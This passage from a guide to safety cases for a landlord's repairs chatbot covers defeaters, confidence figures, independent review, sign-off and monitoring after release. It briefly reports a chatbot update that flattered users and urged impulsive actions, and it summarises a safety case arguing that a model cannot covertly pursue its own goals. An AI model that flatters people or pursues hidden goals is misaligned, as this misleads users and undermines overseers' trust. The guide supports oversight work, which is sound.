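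Honest people can have this bias. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning that aims at an accurate answer from reasoning that aims at a particular one. They worry that developers who write a case for their own system will slip into the second kind. At the association, a project manager might see a reply with the gas number in its third paragraph and sincerely count it as a pass.

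Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar objection about AI companies in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He thinks writing a safety case puts researchers in the wrong frame of mind. In his view, the effect is worse because a company that failed to produce a good case would very probably carry on anyway, so the researchers would be under pressure mainly to make the company look good. He would rather companies published a risk report covering incidents, interviews with employees, commitments the company broke and gaps in the evidence. The report would include the strongest arguments on both sides and would not need to reach a verdict.

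Greenblatt considers the objection that this gives up the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce and the company controls most of it, saying that nobody has strong evidence of danger sounds like permission to continue, while saying that the company cannot show its model is safe sounds like a reason to pause. He agrees that the burden belongs to developers but doubts that anyone would take strong action just because a developer had failed to meet it. He would accept a safety case inside the risk report, where others can criticise it.

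His argument is weaker for a landlord's chat page than for a frontier model. He is concerned with catastrophes, about which people disagree widely and have little data. The association can count missed emergencies, and it set its limit before the test, so everyone can see if its case fails. The association also needs a yes or no, which a collection of evidence doesn't provide. But his doubt about whether a company would stop applies equally to an association that has already paid for the software and printed the posters.

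In their reply to Greenblatt, Feakins and colleagues agree with much of what he says. They think he has described a bad safety case, the kind a developer assembles once the system is finished. In their account, a proper case grows out of risk management from the start of development. The developer collects evidence about each risk and changes the design in response.

For a deployer that bought its model, this reply covers only part of the system. The supplier finished training the model before the association signed the contract, so nothing the association discovers now can affect that training. The association did choose the prompt, filters, account permissions and rota. Early work has already helped there, because writing part 3 exposed the gap in weekend checks.

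Even for those parts, the reply addresses when evidence is collected more than the team's motive. A team that wants to launch can collect one-sided evidence as easily at the start as at the end, so it still needs a procedure that requires someone to look for contrary evidence.

### Writing down what would make each step false

The usual procedure is to search for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) summarises a method that makes this search part of writing the case. The case's writers build the argument for safety, then they or other people attack it and record every attack with its own supporting argument. Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it concerns counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top-level claim.

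Barrett and colleagues describe three ways to attack a claim. The first is to produce evidence that it is false, such as a message about carbon monoxide that the emergency filter missed last week. The second is to question the quality of the evidence, for instance because the graders were tired by the five-hundredth reply. The third is to accept the evidence but deny that the claim follows from it, as the call handler did in objecting that test messages don't read like those from frightened tenants. Authors find the third kind of problem hardest to see in their own work, because every fact in the step is correct.

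In one of their examples, a developer claims it would take a dangerous AI system offline within a day, and its evidence is a successful rehearsal of the emergency procedure. The defeater is evidence that the company wouldn't follow the procedure under pressure. A rehearsal loses no sales, so it is weak evidence of what executives would do when a shutdown is expensive.

In a short case, the authors can complete the sentence "This would be false if ..." for each claim. Barrett and colleagues also suggest a "pre-mortem", in which the team imagines that the safety case has failed and asks what the most likely reason was. People who are reluctant to criticise a colleague's plan often find it easier to explain an imaginary failure.

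Each defeater then needs a response:

- Answer it, with evidence or reasoning that shows it to be wrong. The authors keep the answer on file, because the next reader will probably have the same doubt.
- If it is right, change the system or narrow the claim until the defeater no longer applies.
- If neither is possible, carry it forward as a residual doubt for somebody to accept or reject.

Carrying a doubt forward is the easiest option to abuse. Bloomfield and Rushby let authors do so only after assessing the risk it brings, and they want all but negligible risks eliminated. They also have authors consider residual doubts together. Ten small doubts about ten pieces of evidence may be tolerable, but they amount to a large doubt if the same overworked tester produced all the evidence.

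When time is limited, it makes sense to start with defeaters that are probably right and easy to check, particularly if they threaten a claim that much of the case depends on. Barrett and colleagues recommend roughly this order. A team that starts with the doubts it expects to dismiss can spend weeks on them before reaching the one that stops the release.

A list of defeaters is also open to confirmation bias. Authors can fill it with doubts they already know how to answer, and the result looks candid. This is one reason to have someone else add to it.

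### Stating confidence in words and numbers

A person who has to sign the case will want to know how sure its authors are, which is separate from how risky the system is. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun tomorrow and her record shows that such predictions come true 19 times in 20, the 95 per cent describes how far to trust the forecast, not the weather itself.

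The repairs case gives an upper bound on the miss rate with 95 per cent confidence, which a reader could easily mistake for confidence in the whole argument. That figure covers only the possibility that a system over the limit passed the test by luck. The argument also assumes that the test messages resemble real ones, the graders were reliable, the association tested the version it will use, and tenants report no more than 200 emergencies a year.

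Suppose confidence in each of these five premises, counting luck as one, is 95 per cent. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. Adding the five doubts of 5 per cent instead gives at most a 25 per cent chance that at least one premise fails, so the chance that all five hold is at least 75 per cent. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the second doesn't need it, because the chance that at least one premise fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances.

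Barrett and colleagues expanded one small branch of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues into seven parts and applied both calculations to it. A full case has many such branches. To be 95 per cent sure of this one, a developer would have to be about 99.3 per cent sure of every part. With lower illustrative figures for the parts, multiplication gave 20 per cent confidence in the branch, and adding the doubts gave a lower bound of zero.

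These methods also penalise thoroughness. If the association notices a sixth premise, that the telephone numbers are up to date, and is 95 per cent sure of that as well, its confidence falls from 77 to 74 per cent, even though the case is better for stating a premise it already depended on. A manager who rewarded high figures would encourage authors to leave premises out.

The individual figures are also hard to source. Barrett and colleagues tried a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 questions from a public forecasting site, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's users. The panel then estimated how likely each of the eight defeaters in the cyberattack template was to be right. Seven of the estimates were between 62 and 73 per cent. Repeated runs gave similar answers, so the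 method is reproducible, but copies of one model may share the same mistake, and near-identical scores for seven quite different doubts suggest that the model had little information to base them on.

Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby provide methods for calculating confidence, but they call these methods fairly weak and think they are mainly useful for deciding how much effort a given risk deserves.

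Words have a different weakness, since "high confidence" can mean almost anything. Writers can fix this by giving the reasons for their confidence and saying which premise they trust least. For hazard 1, they might write: "We are confident that we tested the right version, because a technician compared the settings. We are much less sure that our volunteers write as tenants do in a real emergency, and one evening of real messages could change our minds." A director can act on that, for example by paying for a better test, but would find it hard to know what to do with "77 per cent".

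### What an independent reviewer can check in half a day

Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism, first by the people who wrote the safety case, then by colleagues who did not work on it, and then by outsiders. They compare this to a trial, where the biases of the defence and the prosecution more or less cancel out. They also mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

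The comparison with a trial is generous to a small organisation. A prosecutor has time to prepare and powers to obtain evidence, but the association's staff have worked on the assistant for months and the reviewer may have an afternoon. An afternoon is still worth having if the reviewer spends it on the raw material and doesn't just read the summary:

1. Read the top claim and the intended use, then look at the chat page and the posters to see whether they promise anything more. (30 minutes)
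2. Compare the model release, prompt and filter settings in service with those in the test record. (30 minutes)
3. Take the most dangerous hazard and follow one line of argument down to the original files. Read 50 test messages with their replies, and find out who wrote them and who graded them. (90 minutes)
4. Repeat the authors' own check that each claim follows from the ones below it. (30 minutes)
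5. Ask a call handler and the technician, separately, what worries them, and see whether their answers are on the list of doubts. (30 minutes)
6. Send the assistant 20 messages about emergencies. (30 minutes)

The last step can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Even if the assistant handles all 20 messages correctly, its miss rate could be as high as 14 per cent, or 28 missed emergencies a year. To check the association's figure independently, outside testers would need to write or choose several hundred messages without help from the people who built the filters, and grade the replies themselves. Only a test like that can find mistakes that the association's staff would never have thought to look for, because a reviewer who reads the files sees only what somebody chose to record.

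The reviewer also needs some independence. Greenblatt wants reviewers of AI companies to be publicly known and free of conflicts of interest. They should be able to request more information and comment on whether they received enough, and the company could respond before publication. He isn't certain that outsiders are much better than a company's own employees, but he notes that the public can more easily criticise a company for turning away a particular outside group than for how it staffs an internal team. The association could exchange reviews with another landlord, which would take each of them an afternoon. A consultant paid by the model's supplier would be a poor choice.

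None of this lets the association or its reviewer look inside the supplier's model. Whether anyone should have that right is now a political question in Britain. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims as one of ten gaps. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it depends on voluntary cooperation. The committee pointed out that this does not guarantee access before release, or action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's.

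Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports evidence to the committee that companies apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their systems meet them. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the Institute, with legal powers to require independent verification. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access.

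The government may or may not adopt these recommendations. On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement around four "guardrails". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists checks by independent experts as one of them. A repairs chat would probably not count as high-risk under the committee's scheme, so the association would still have to arrange its own review. The association might benefit indirectly, because an independent evaluator's report on the supplier's model would be better evidence than the supplier's own description.

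### Three doubts about the repairs assistant

In the invented example, the reviewer finds a problem at the third step. Part 5 says that tenants typed the test messages, but the files show that repairs staff typed 90 of the 600. Those 90 describe emergencies in the association's sheltered housing, which is flats for older people with some support on site. No resident there had volunteered, so two officers filled the gap and nobody corrected the text. The list of doubts now includes these three:

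| Defeater | Response | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, not tenants, wrote all the test messages from sheltered housing. | It is right. Narrow the claim. | Tenants in sheltered housing cannot use Version 1. |
| The graders may have overlooked up to one faulty reply in ten. | Answer it with a longer test. | The test grows to 700 messages, all by tenants. |
| A tenant who does not recognise an emergency may describe it badly and may not telephone either. | Add a safeguard and carry the rest forward. | A call handler reads every conversation within an hour. |

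The first defeater leaves the association with no evidence about how these residents would report a gas leak. It could delay the launch and look for volunteers in sheltered housing, but it chooses to exclude those residents for now. The intended use now begins "Adult tenants of the association, except those in sheltered housing", and the top claim has the same exception. Because tenants log in and the system has their addresses, the page can show these residents the telephone numbers instead of the chat. A tenant whose mother lives in sheltered housing could still write about her flat from his own account.

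Narrowing the claim should also lower the limit on missed emergencies. About 30 of the 200 emergencies a year come from sheltered housing, which leaves 170. The association had set its limit at half of what the telephone line misses, so for 170 emergencies the limit should fall from 1 miss a year to 0.85. If it stayed at 1, the association would have excluded the tenants it knew least about and relaxed the standard for everyone else.

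Without the 90 messages from staff, 510 remain, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises to almost 0.6 per cent, which is over the limit. The association therefore decides that a single new miss would mean failure, then collects 190 new messages from tenants in its other buildings and finds no misses. Even if the graders overlook one faulty reply in ten, so that the 700 messages count as only 630, the bound is about 0.48 per cent, or 0.8 missed emergencies a year. This answers the second defeater.

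More test messages won't settle the third doubt, because the volunteers knew something was wrong. The medium rating for hazard 1 still depends on the call handlers' guess about how many tenants would telephone. The authors had proposed to carry this doubt forward unchanged.

### Accepting the risk or refusing it

The risk owner is the named person with the authority and responsibility to accept or refuse the residual risk. Feakins and colleagues describe the choice as accepting the risk or applying more resources. In the example, the risk owner is the association's director of housing, and she chooses to apply more resources by having a call handler read every conversation. The assistant will have about 110 conversations a day, so if each takes a minute to read, the daily review will take just under two hours. The team writing the safety case then has to add this review to the human roles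 in part 2 and delete the sentence in part 5 that said they had found no other practicable safeguard.

The director is a better risk owner than the project manager, whose own work is being judged, or the chief executive, who might sign without reading the case. A risk owner must be able to spend money on safeguards and to stop the launch. If a committee signs, each member can assume that another has read the difficult pages.

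She can refuse in practice only if the association could carry on the next morning without the assistant. It should therefore keep the telephone staff in post, leave the launch date off the posters until after the decision, and have a contract that allows delay without a large penalty. A simple check is to ask before the meeting what would happen if she refused. If nobody can answer, the association has probably already decided to launch, and Greenblatt's objection applies in full.

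An expiry date keeps the burden of proof on the authors, because the assistant shuts down on that date unless they can justify it again. Without one, the approval lasts until somebody finds a reason to withdraw it. Six months suits a new system with an unresolved doubt. By then, about 85 tenants will have reported an emergency in the chat, and the call handlers can ask each of them whether they had phoned anyone before writing.

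Bloomfield and Rushby call the document that justifies a deployment decision a "sentencing statement". For the repairs assistant, half a page is enough:

> I have read the safety case for Version 1 of the repairs assistant and the reviewer's comments. I approve its use until 31 December.
>
> I accept these risks for the association. The assistant may fail to give the emergency number to a tenant with a gas leak who does not realise the danger. Our tests suggest that it will miss fewer than one emergency a year, but the people who wrote the test messages knew that something was wrong, and our tenants may not. If it misses one, up to an hour may pass before we notice, and someone could die in that time.
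>
> My conditions are that tenants in sheltered housing cannot open the chat, that a call handler reads every conversation within an hour, and that the chat closes whenever the handlers fall behind or the emergency telephone line is unstaffed. If any of these is not met, my approval ends.
>
> Margaret Doyle, Director of Housing, 24 June

Colleagues are more likely to ask her to soften the sentence about someone dying than any other. "Residual risk: medium" would be accurate under the association's matrix, but a director could sign that without thinking about a gas explosion. The tenants' panel should see the statement too, since its members and their neighbours would be in the building.

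## Keeping the case valid after release

The director of housing approved the repairs assistant in June, based on tests the housing association had just run. Even if every statement in the safety case was true when she signed it, some could be false by October without anyone having made a mistake. In part 7, the association therefore has to establish that someone will notice when the argument fails and has the power to act.

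### How a sound case becomes false

The supplier may change the model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions, and that the company began to withdraw it three days later. A repairs assistant with this fault might agree with a tenant who thinks his boiler is probably fine.

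Answers can also get worse even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes several weeks of intermittently poor answers from Claude models to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs them.

Someone may edit the system prompt. In 2025, users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X received a version with a modified prompt on three occasions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites explanations that attribute two of these incidents to rogue employees and one to a bad update. At a landlord, the person responsible is more likely to be a helpful officer who pastes an old telephone number into the guidance, or a technician who gives the booking account an extra permission.

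Users' behaviour can also change. The medium rating for missed emergencies depends on the assumption that most tenants who smell gas will telephone as well as write. After six months of good answers about taps, some may stop telephoning, so the assistant's success with routine repairs could weaken the safety case. A few tenants will discover which words get them an earlier visit and tell their neighbours. Other assumptions can become false without any change to the software, for example if the emergency telephone line is no longer staffed at weekends.

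Safety cases for frontier models have the same problem. Google DeepMind published one arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals, because it lacked the necessary stealth or awareness of its situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that the developer is working to improve some of the underlying abilities because they make products more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to justify how long the case would stay valid and explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

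### Indicators and dynamic safety cases

One remedy is to attach a measurement to each claim that might fail. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, calls this a safety performance indicator. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) quotes the standard's definition, which amounts to a number, a threshold and a claim that fails if the number crosses the threshold. Besides the system's behaviour, indicators can cover whether the assumptions in the case are true and whether field data look as expected, according to *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020), a set of introductory slides.

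A lagging indicator counts failures that have already happened, such as missed emergencies. A leading indicator gives warning before anyone gets hurt. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. For the repairs assistant, a good leading indicator is how many emergencies the filter missed but the model caught. In these cases the tenant still got the right phone number, but one of the two safeguards failed.

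Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false while its indicator looks fine. For example, the count of missed emergencies will stay at zero if nobody recognises a miss. They therefore suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If an accident happens without a warning from any lower-level indicator, the set of indicators is inadequate.

A dynamic safety case connects such indicators to the argument, so that new information changes the status of specific claims. Cârlan and colleagues proposed such a system for frontier AI in 2024. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, it links claims to the AI system's state and to live measurements, and partly automates revision of the case. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a method in which engineers leave placeholders in the argument for claims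 they can confirm only once the system is in operation. Results from monitors can then strengthen, weaken or reopen the matching claims.

If the model's identifier no longer matched the one in the association's test record, the software would reopen the claim that the association tested the version in service. The miss rate claim and the top claim both depend on that claim, so they would lose their support until somebody reran the tests or restored the old version.

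Later trials have been modest. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tested the idea in a driving simulator on software that detects traffic cones. Their initial confidence came from a test in which the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106. During simulated driving, a monitor recorded a violation whenever the software missed too large a share of the nearby cones. Confidence rose gradually without violations and fell immediately when one occurred. They deliberately departed from ordinary statistical updating, in which one more failure would barely affect confidence based on such a long record.

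*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses safety measurements to revise the risk assessment for an aircraft that taxis autonomously. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes an automotive system that combines a safety case with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. These examples show that the techniques can work, but they are weak evidence that an organisation using them would act sooner. Herd and Heinemann's simulator also provides the position of every cone, whereas the association doesn't know which messages were emergencies until somebody reads them.

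### What a small team can run

The association can get most of the benefit from a change log, a fixed regression test, an incident log, a review date and a rule for suspension.

Each entry in the change log gives the date, the change, who approved it and which claims it affects. The log should include changes to staffing and suppliers as well as software. Someone then compares the log with the version record in part 2, because a setting that differs from the record without a log entry is itself an incident.

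A regression test checks whether something that used to work still does. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, prompt, retrieval method or main documents change. The association could use 100 emergency messages and 50 others, including honest questions about fuses. It should also run them every week, because a supplier may change something without telling anyone.

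A pass mark for each kind of risk is safer than one overall score. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming tasks to seven Claude models. Code for logins and databases mostly worked across models, while tasks that required a strict output format often failed. Similarly, a new model might answer more questions about taps correctly and fewer about fuses. One piece of code passed every test one day and failed one test the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change to the model, but the models' answers also varied between identical runs, so the failure could have been chance.

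Passing the regression test is limited evidence. A version that misses 3 per cent of emergencies has a 5 per cent chance of getting all 100 right, and one that misses 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance. Staff will also learn the messages and adjust the prompt to suit them. The association should therefore keep the 700 messages from its main test away from anyone who edits the prompt or filters, and save them for bigger changes.

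*A Structured Approach* suggests arguing that an updated system shows no statistically significant decline from the previous version. This is a poor rule for a small team because a small test rarely finds a significant difference, so ten versions in a row could pass while each is slightly worse than the last. It is better to compare each version with the limit on missed emergencies, because that limit stays the same. The paper includes this argument in a pattern for systems that keep changing, but its case study uses a different pattern and so provides no evidence that this one works.

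The incident log covers missed emergencies, near misses, complaints and faults that contractors find on arrival. Each entry includes the claim it casts doubt on. The team reviews both logs every quarter and must do a fuller review in December, when the director's approval expires.

### Which changes need new tests, a new argument or a new case

To classify a change, the association can ask which part of the safety case it has made false.

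| What is no longer true | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The regression results describe the system in service. | An officer rewords a page about dripping taps. | Run the regression test. |
| The main test describes the system in service. | The supplier replaces the model, or a manager edits the emergency instructions in the prompt. | Run the main test with all 700 messages. |
| A reason in the argument holds. | Tenants can now send photographs, or staff read only some conversations. | Write a new argument, find evidence for it and ask the director to accept it. |
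| The top claim covers the actual use. | The association admits sheltered housing, or lets the assistant cancel visits. | Write a new case and get a new signature. |

A new case can reuse old evidence but must show that the evidence still applies. Small changes add up, so the association should run the main test after every ten prompt edits, even if each edit passed the regression test. If a correction is urgent, such as fixing a wrong gas emergency number, the association should make it immediately and run the test afterwards.

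*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also sorts changes by their effect on interfaces. An update that preserves a component's interface contract, meaning what other components can rely on it to do, may need only local checks, while a change to the boundary between components may invalidate several claims. This distinction works well for the booking system. But a language model can keep accepting and returning text in the same format while its advice changes completely, so the tests are still needed when the format stays the same.

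### What to ask of suppliers

The first request to the supplier is for a pinned version, a dated release kept available under a fixed name. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning because faults from a supplier's update can otherwise go unnoticed until users complain. Chishti and colleagues cite a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent in three months of 2023. They describe this as a change without a new version, but Chauvin and colleagues say the original study openly compared different versions. If so, the example is a good argument for pinning.

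Pinning may not prevent every change. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses where companies serve their models, and compared the probabilities for the first fragment of each reply. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, at seven of ten providers. None was at OpenAI, and 34 involved open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and host. Two of the providers they contacted did not reply, and two others declined to give details. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint. It works only if the provider discloses these probabilities, and it doesn't show whether a change matters. For the association, an alert would be a reason to run the regression test that day.

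The second request is for advance notice of retirement, because suppliers eventually retire pinned versions. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for publicly released models, after which requests to the old model fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 61 days, from 30 September to 30 November 2026. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three for specialised ones and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. But it lists GPT-4.1 with three months between notice and shutdown. A cloud company that resells a model may set its own retirement dates.

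Sixty days is a short time to test a replacement, revise the case, find a reviewer and get a signature. The association should keep its test messages and prompts on its own computers, since suppliers retire tools as well as models. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its stored-prompt service and its hosted testing tool.

The third request is for incident reports and a promise to send them quickly. Anthropic published its account of the 2025 bugs on 17 September, after fixing them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in February 2026 the company restored a ChatGPT model's thinking-time setting, which it had accidentally reduced in January. Such reports help explain an odd result, but they arrive too late to protect a tenant.

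A report should also name the affected products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces worse answers in the company's coding tool and two related products to three changes that did not affect the interface other companies' software uses. A landlord has little power to negotiate with a large model company, but it can choose between suppliers on their published terms. It can probably get more concessions from the smaller firm that hosts its chat page, including a ban on changing the model, prompt or filters without written approval.

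### How slowly field data reveal a rare failure

Suppose the tests were misleading and the assistant really misses 3 per cent of emergencies. With 200 emergencies a year, the original figure for all tenants, that is six misses a year. A quarter has about 50 emergencies, so the chance of seeing no miss is:

> 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22, or 22 per cent

An assistant with six times the permitted number of misses would therefore have more than a 20 per cent chance of showing none in its first quarter, even if every miss were reported. Without sheltered housing, there are only 170 emergencies a year, and the chance rises to 27 per cent. Bringing the chance below 5 per cent would take about 100 emergencies, or seven months, and the director's approval expires before then.

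Tenants will not report every miss. Someone who doesn't recognise a gas leak and gets a visit for next Tuesday may think the chat worked well. If there are 200 emergencies a year and the association hears about one miss in three, the chance of three months without a report is about 60 per cent. A lack of complaints is very weak evidence that the assistant is safe, so staff have to look for misses in the conversations.

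The director has already required a call handler to read every conversation within an hour. This takes nearly two hours a day, so somebody will eventually propose reading one in ten. A random sample of one in ten would catch only a tenth of the emergencies the filter missed, and would have an 86 per cent chance of finding none in a quarter. If the association can't keep reading everything, it should use a second, more sensitive filter to pick out any message that might describe an emergency. Staff would read all of those and a random sample of the rest. Reading only the conversations the original filter flagged as emergencies would not reveal the ones it missed.

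Readers also lose concentration, particularly if they see a real miss only once a year or so. The technician can add one invented conversation with a faulty reply each week and record whether the handler finds it. Contractors provide another check, because they will sometimes find a gas leak on a visit the assistant booked as routine.

Near misses can reveal a problem sooner. If the filter alone misses 2 per cent of emergencies, the handler should see about one such case a quarter. If its miss rate rises to 10 per cent, the handler should see about four, with only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing none. The model may still be catching most of these emergencies, giving the association time to repair the filter.

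### Triggers and the power to stop

The invented trigger table links each important assumption to something that staff can observe:

| Assumption | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first reply gives the right emergency number. | One miss | Repairs manager | Telephone the tenant at once. Close the chat until the cause is known and repaired. |
| Misses stay within the limit of 0.85 a year. | Two misses in a quarter | Director of housing | Suspend the assistant and review the whole case. |
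| The filter catches nearly all emergencies. | Three near misses in a quarter | Digital services manager | Repair the filter and test it on new messages. |
| Tenants report about 170 emergencies a year in the chat. | More than 45 in a quarter | Repairs manager | Test 100 more messages. |
| Most tenants who smell gas also telephone. | Fewer than seven in ten of the first 40 asked | Building safety manager | Rate the hazard again and ask the director for a new decision. |
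| The system in service is the one in the tests. | Any unexplained difference, or one failed emergency message in the weekly test | Digital services manager | Close the chat. Restore the old version or test the new one. |
| A handler reads every conversation within an hour. | One conversation unread for 60 minutes | Duty call handler | The page closes the chat automatically until the handler catches up. |
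| The supplier keeps the model available. | Notice of a retirement date | Digital services manager | Start testing a replacement within a week. |

An assistant exactly at its limit would have at least one miss in about a fifth of quarters, so one miss doesn't prove that it is over the limit. The chat still closes after one miss because the software may make the same mistake with the next tenant who uses the same words. Two misses in a quarter are much stronger evidence that the assistant is over its limit, since one at the limit would have two or more in only about 2 per cent of quarters.

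The threshold is 45 emergencies a quarter because the main test supports the limit only up to about 178 a year. Chance alone would produce more than 45 in about a third of quarters, and a cold winter would make that more likely. The threshold is still worth having because responding to it takes little work. Another 100 test messages without a miss would support the limit up to about 200 emergencies a year.

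Responses can be smaller than a full shutdown. For self-driving cars, Ratiu and colleagues describe lowering speeds, limiting where the cars may go and, in the most severe case, grounding the whole fleet. The association could block questions about electricity while it repairs the reply filter, or close the chat at night. But if the cause of a missed emergency is unknown, the association can't tell which partial restriction would be enough.

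Any call handler should be able to suspend the assistant without asking permission, and only the director should be able to lift a suspension after a missed emergency. While the assistant is suspended, the page shows the telephone numbers, and the repairs desk needs enough staff to take the extra calls. The association can check this by closing the chat for an hour on a busy Monday morning.

The case should also state the conditions for permanently withdrawing the assistant. These could be that the association can't explain a miss within two weeks, that the same failure returns after a repair, or that the supplier retires the model before a replacement has passed the tests. Each owner in the table needs a deputy with the same powers, because the repairs manager will be on holiday for part of the winter.

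## How aviation and medical devices assure safety

The housing association itself chose the limit on missed emergencies, the reviewer and the rules for suspending the repairs assistant. Companies that build aircraft or medical devices have to satisfy someone outside the company on most of these points.

Aviation relies only partly on explicit safety cases. Manufacturers get civil aircraft certified mainly by showing that the design complies with set standards, whereas British military aircraft need an explicit safety case. According to the Military Aviation Authority, commercial aviation does apply the principles of a safety case, but the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue separately that their own part is safe. This is enough because airliners fly in a stable and well-understood context. Military aircraft do more varied and often more dangerous work, so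 one owner has to argue that the aircraft, its crew and the task are safe together.

### Probability targets for civil aircraft

In the United States, a regulation on system failures applies to large aeroplanes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes guidance on how to meet it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable method, though a company may propose another. Engineers list the ways a function could fail, such as the loss of every airspeed display, and class each of these "failure conditions" by its effects. The worse the effects, the rarer the failure condition has to be:

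| Class | Typical effects | Limit on average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or distress and possibly injuries among passengers | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
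| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The figure of one in a billion dates from the certification of Concorde. The British regulator took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a limit of one in 10 million for all such causes together. It then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them:

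> 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each one

The target therefore rests on a rough accident rate and a convenient round number. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed using it have had an acceptable record. The agency uses the numbers to supplement engineering judgement, and a calculation that meets the target is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen.

Engineers calculate such a figure by combining the known failure rates of components, because nobody could confirm it by testing. The 3/*n* rule that the association used for its test messages would require three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers must also show that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

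A backup can also break without anybody noticing. Suppose a main system fails once in a million hours and its backup is out of order, unnoticed, for one-thousandth of the time. If the two failures are independent, they coincide about once in a billion hours. The FAA wants manufacturers to eliminate such hidden failures where practical. Where that isn't practical, it accepts a design if the backup's failure rate multiplied by the time a failure could go unnoticed is no more than 1/1,000.

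The association could apply this test to its list of emergency telephone numbers, which both the filter and the guidance pages use. If someone enters a wrong number once in five years (another invented figure), the monthly check in the hazard log gives 0.2 × 1/12, or 1/60, which is far too high. A program that compared the list with the emergency services' published numbers every day would lower this to about 1/1,800. The program would cost almost nothing and would not depend on how the language model works.

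The FAA is stricter about people, and does not think it feasible at present to put a probability on errors by pilots or mechanics. If a design depends on the crew's response, the manufacturer has to verify that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. In complex situations this may take a simulator or a test flight, and if the crew can't cope, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. By this standard, the call handlers' estimate that nine in ten tenants who smell gas would telephone should not be used in a calculation. The association would do better to watch volunteers respond to a realistic message.

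### Software levels, traceability and configuration

Failure rates are much less useful for software, because it doesn't wear out. A design mistake is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Engineers can find such mistakes in simple systems by testing everything. The FAA accepts that this is impossible or impractical for complex systems, so it lets manufacturers rely on development assurance, which is strict control over how engineers specify, write and check the system.

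The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 with its European counterpart. According to Holloway's *Explicate ‘78* (2015), compliance with the previous edition had been the main route to approval for airliner software for about two decades. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the standard is neither mandatory nor the only acceptable method, but a company that chooses it must follow it in every applicable respect.

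Software receives a level from A to E according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. Rapita Systems, a company that sells software testing tools, counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. By its count, 33 of the objectives at level A require independence, meaning that someone other than the author checks the work, compared with 5 at level D. Meeting all 71 objectives gives people more confidence that the engineers have found their mistakes, but it does not show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

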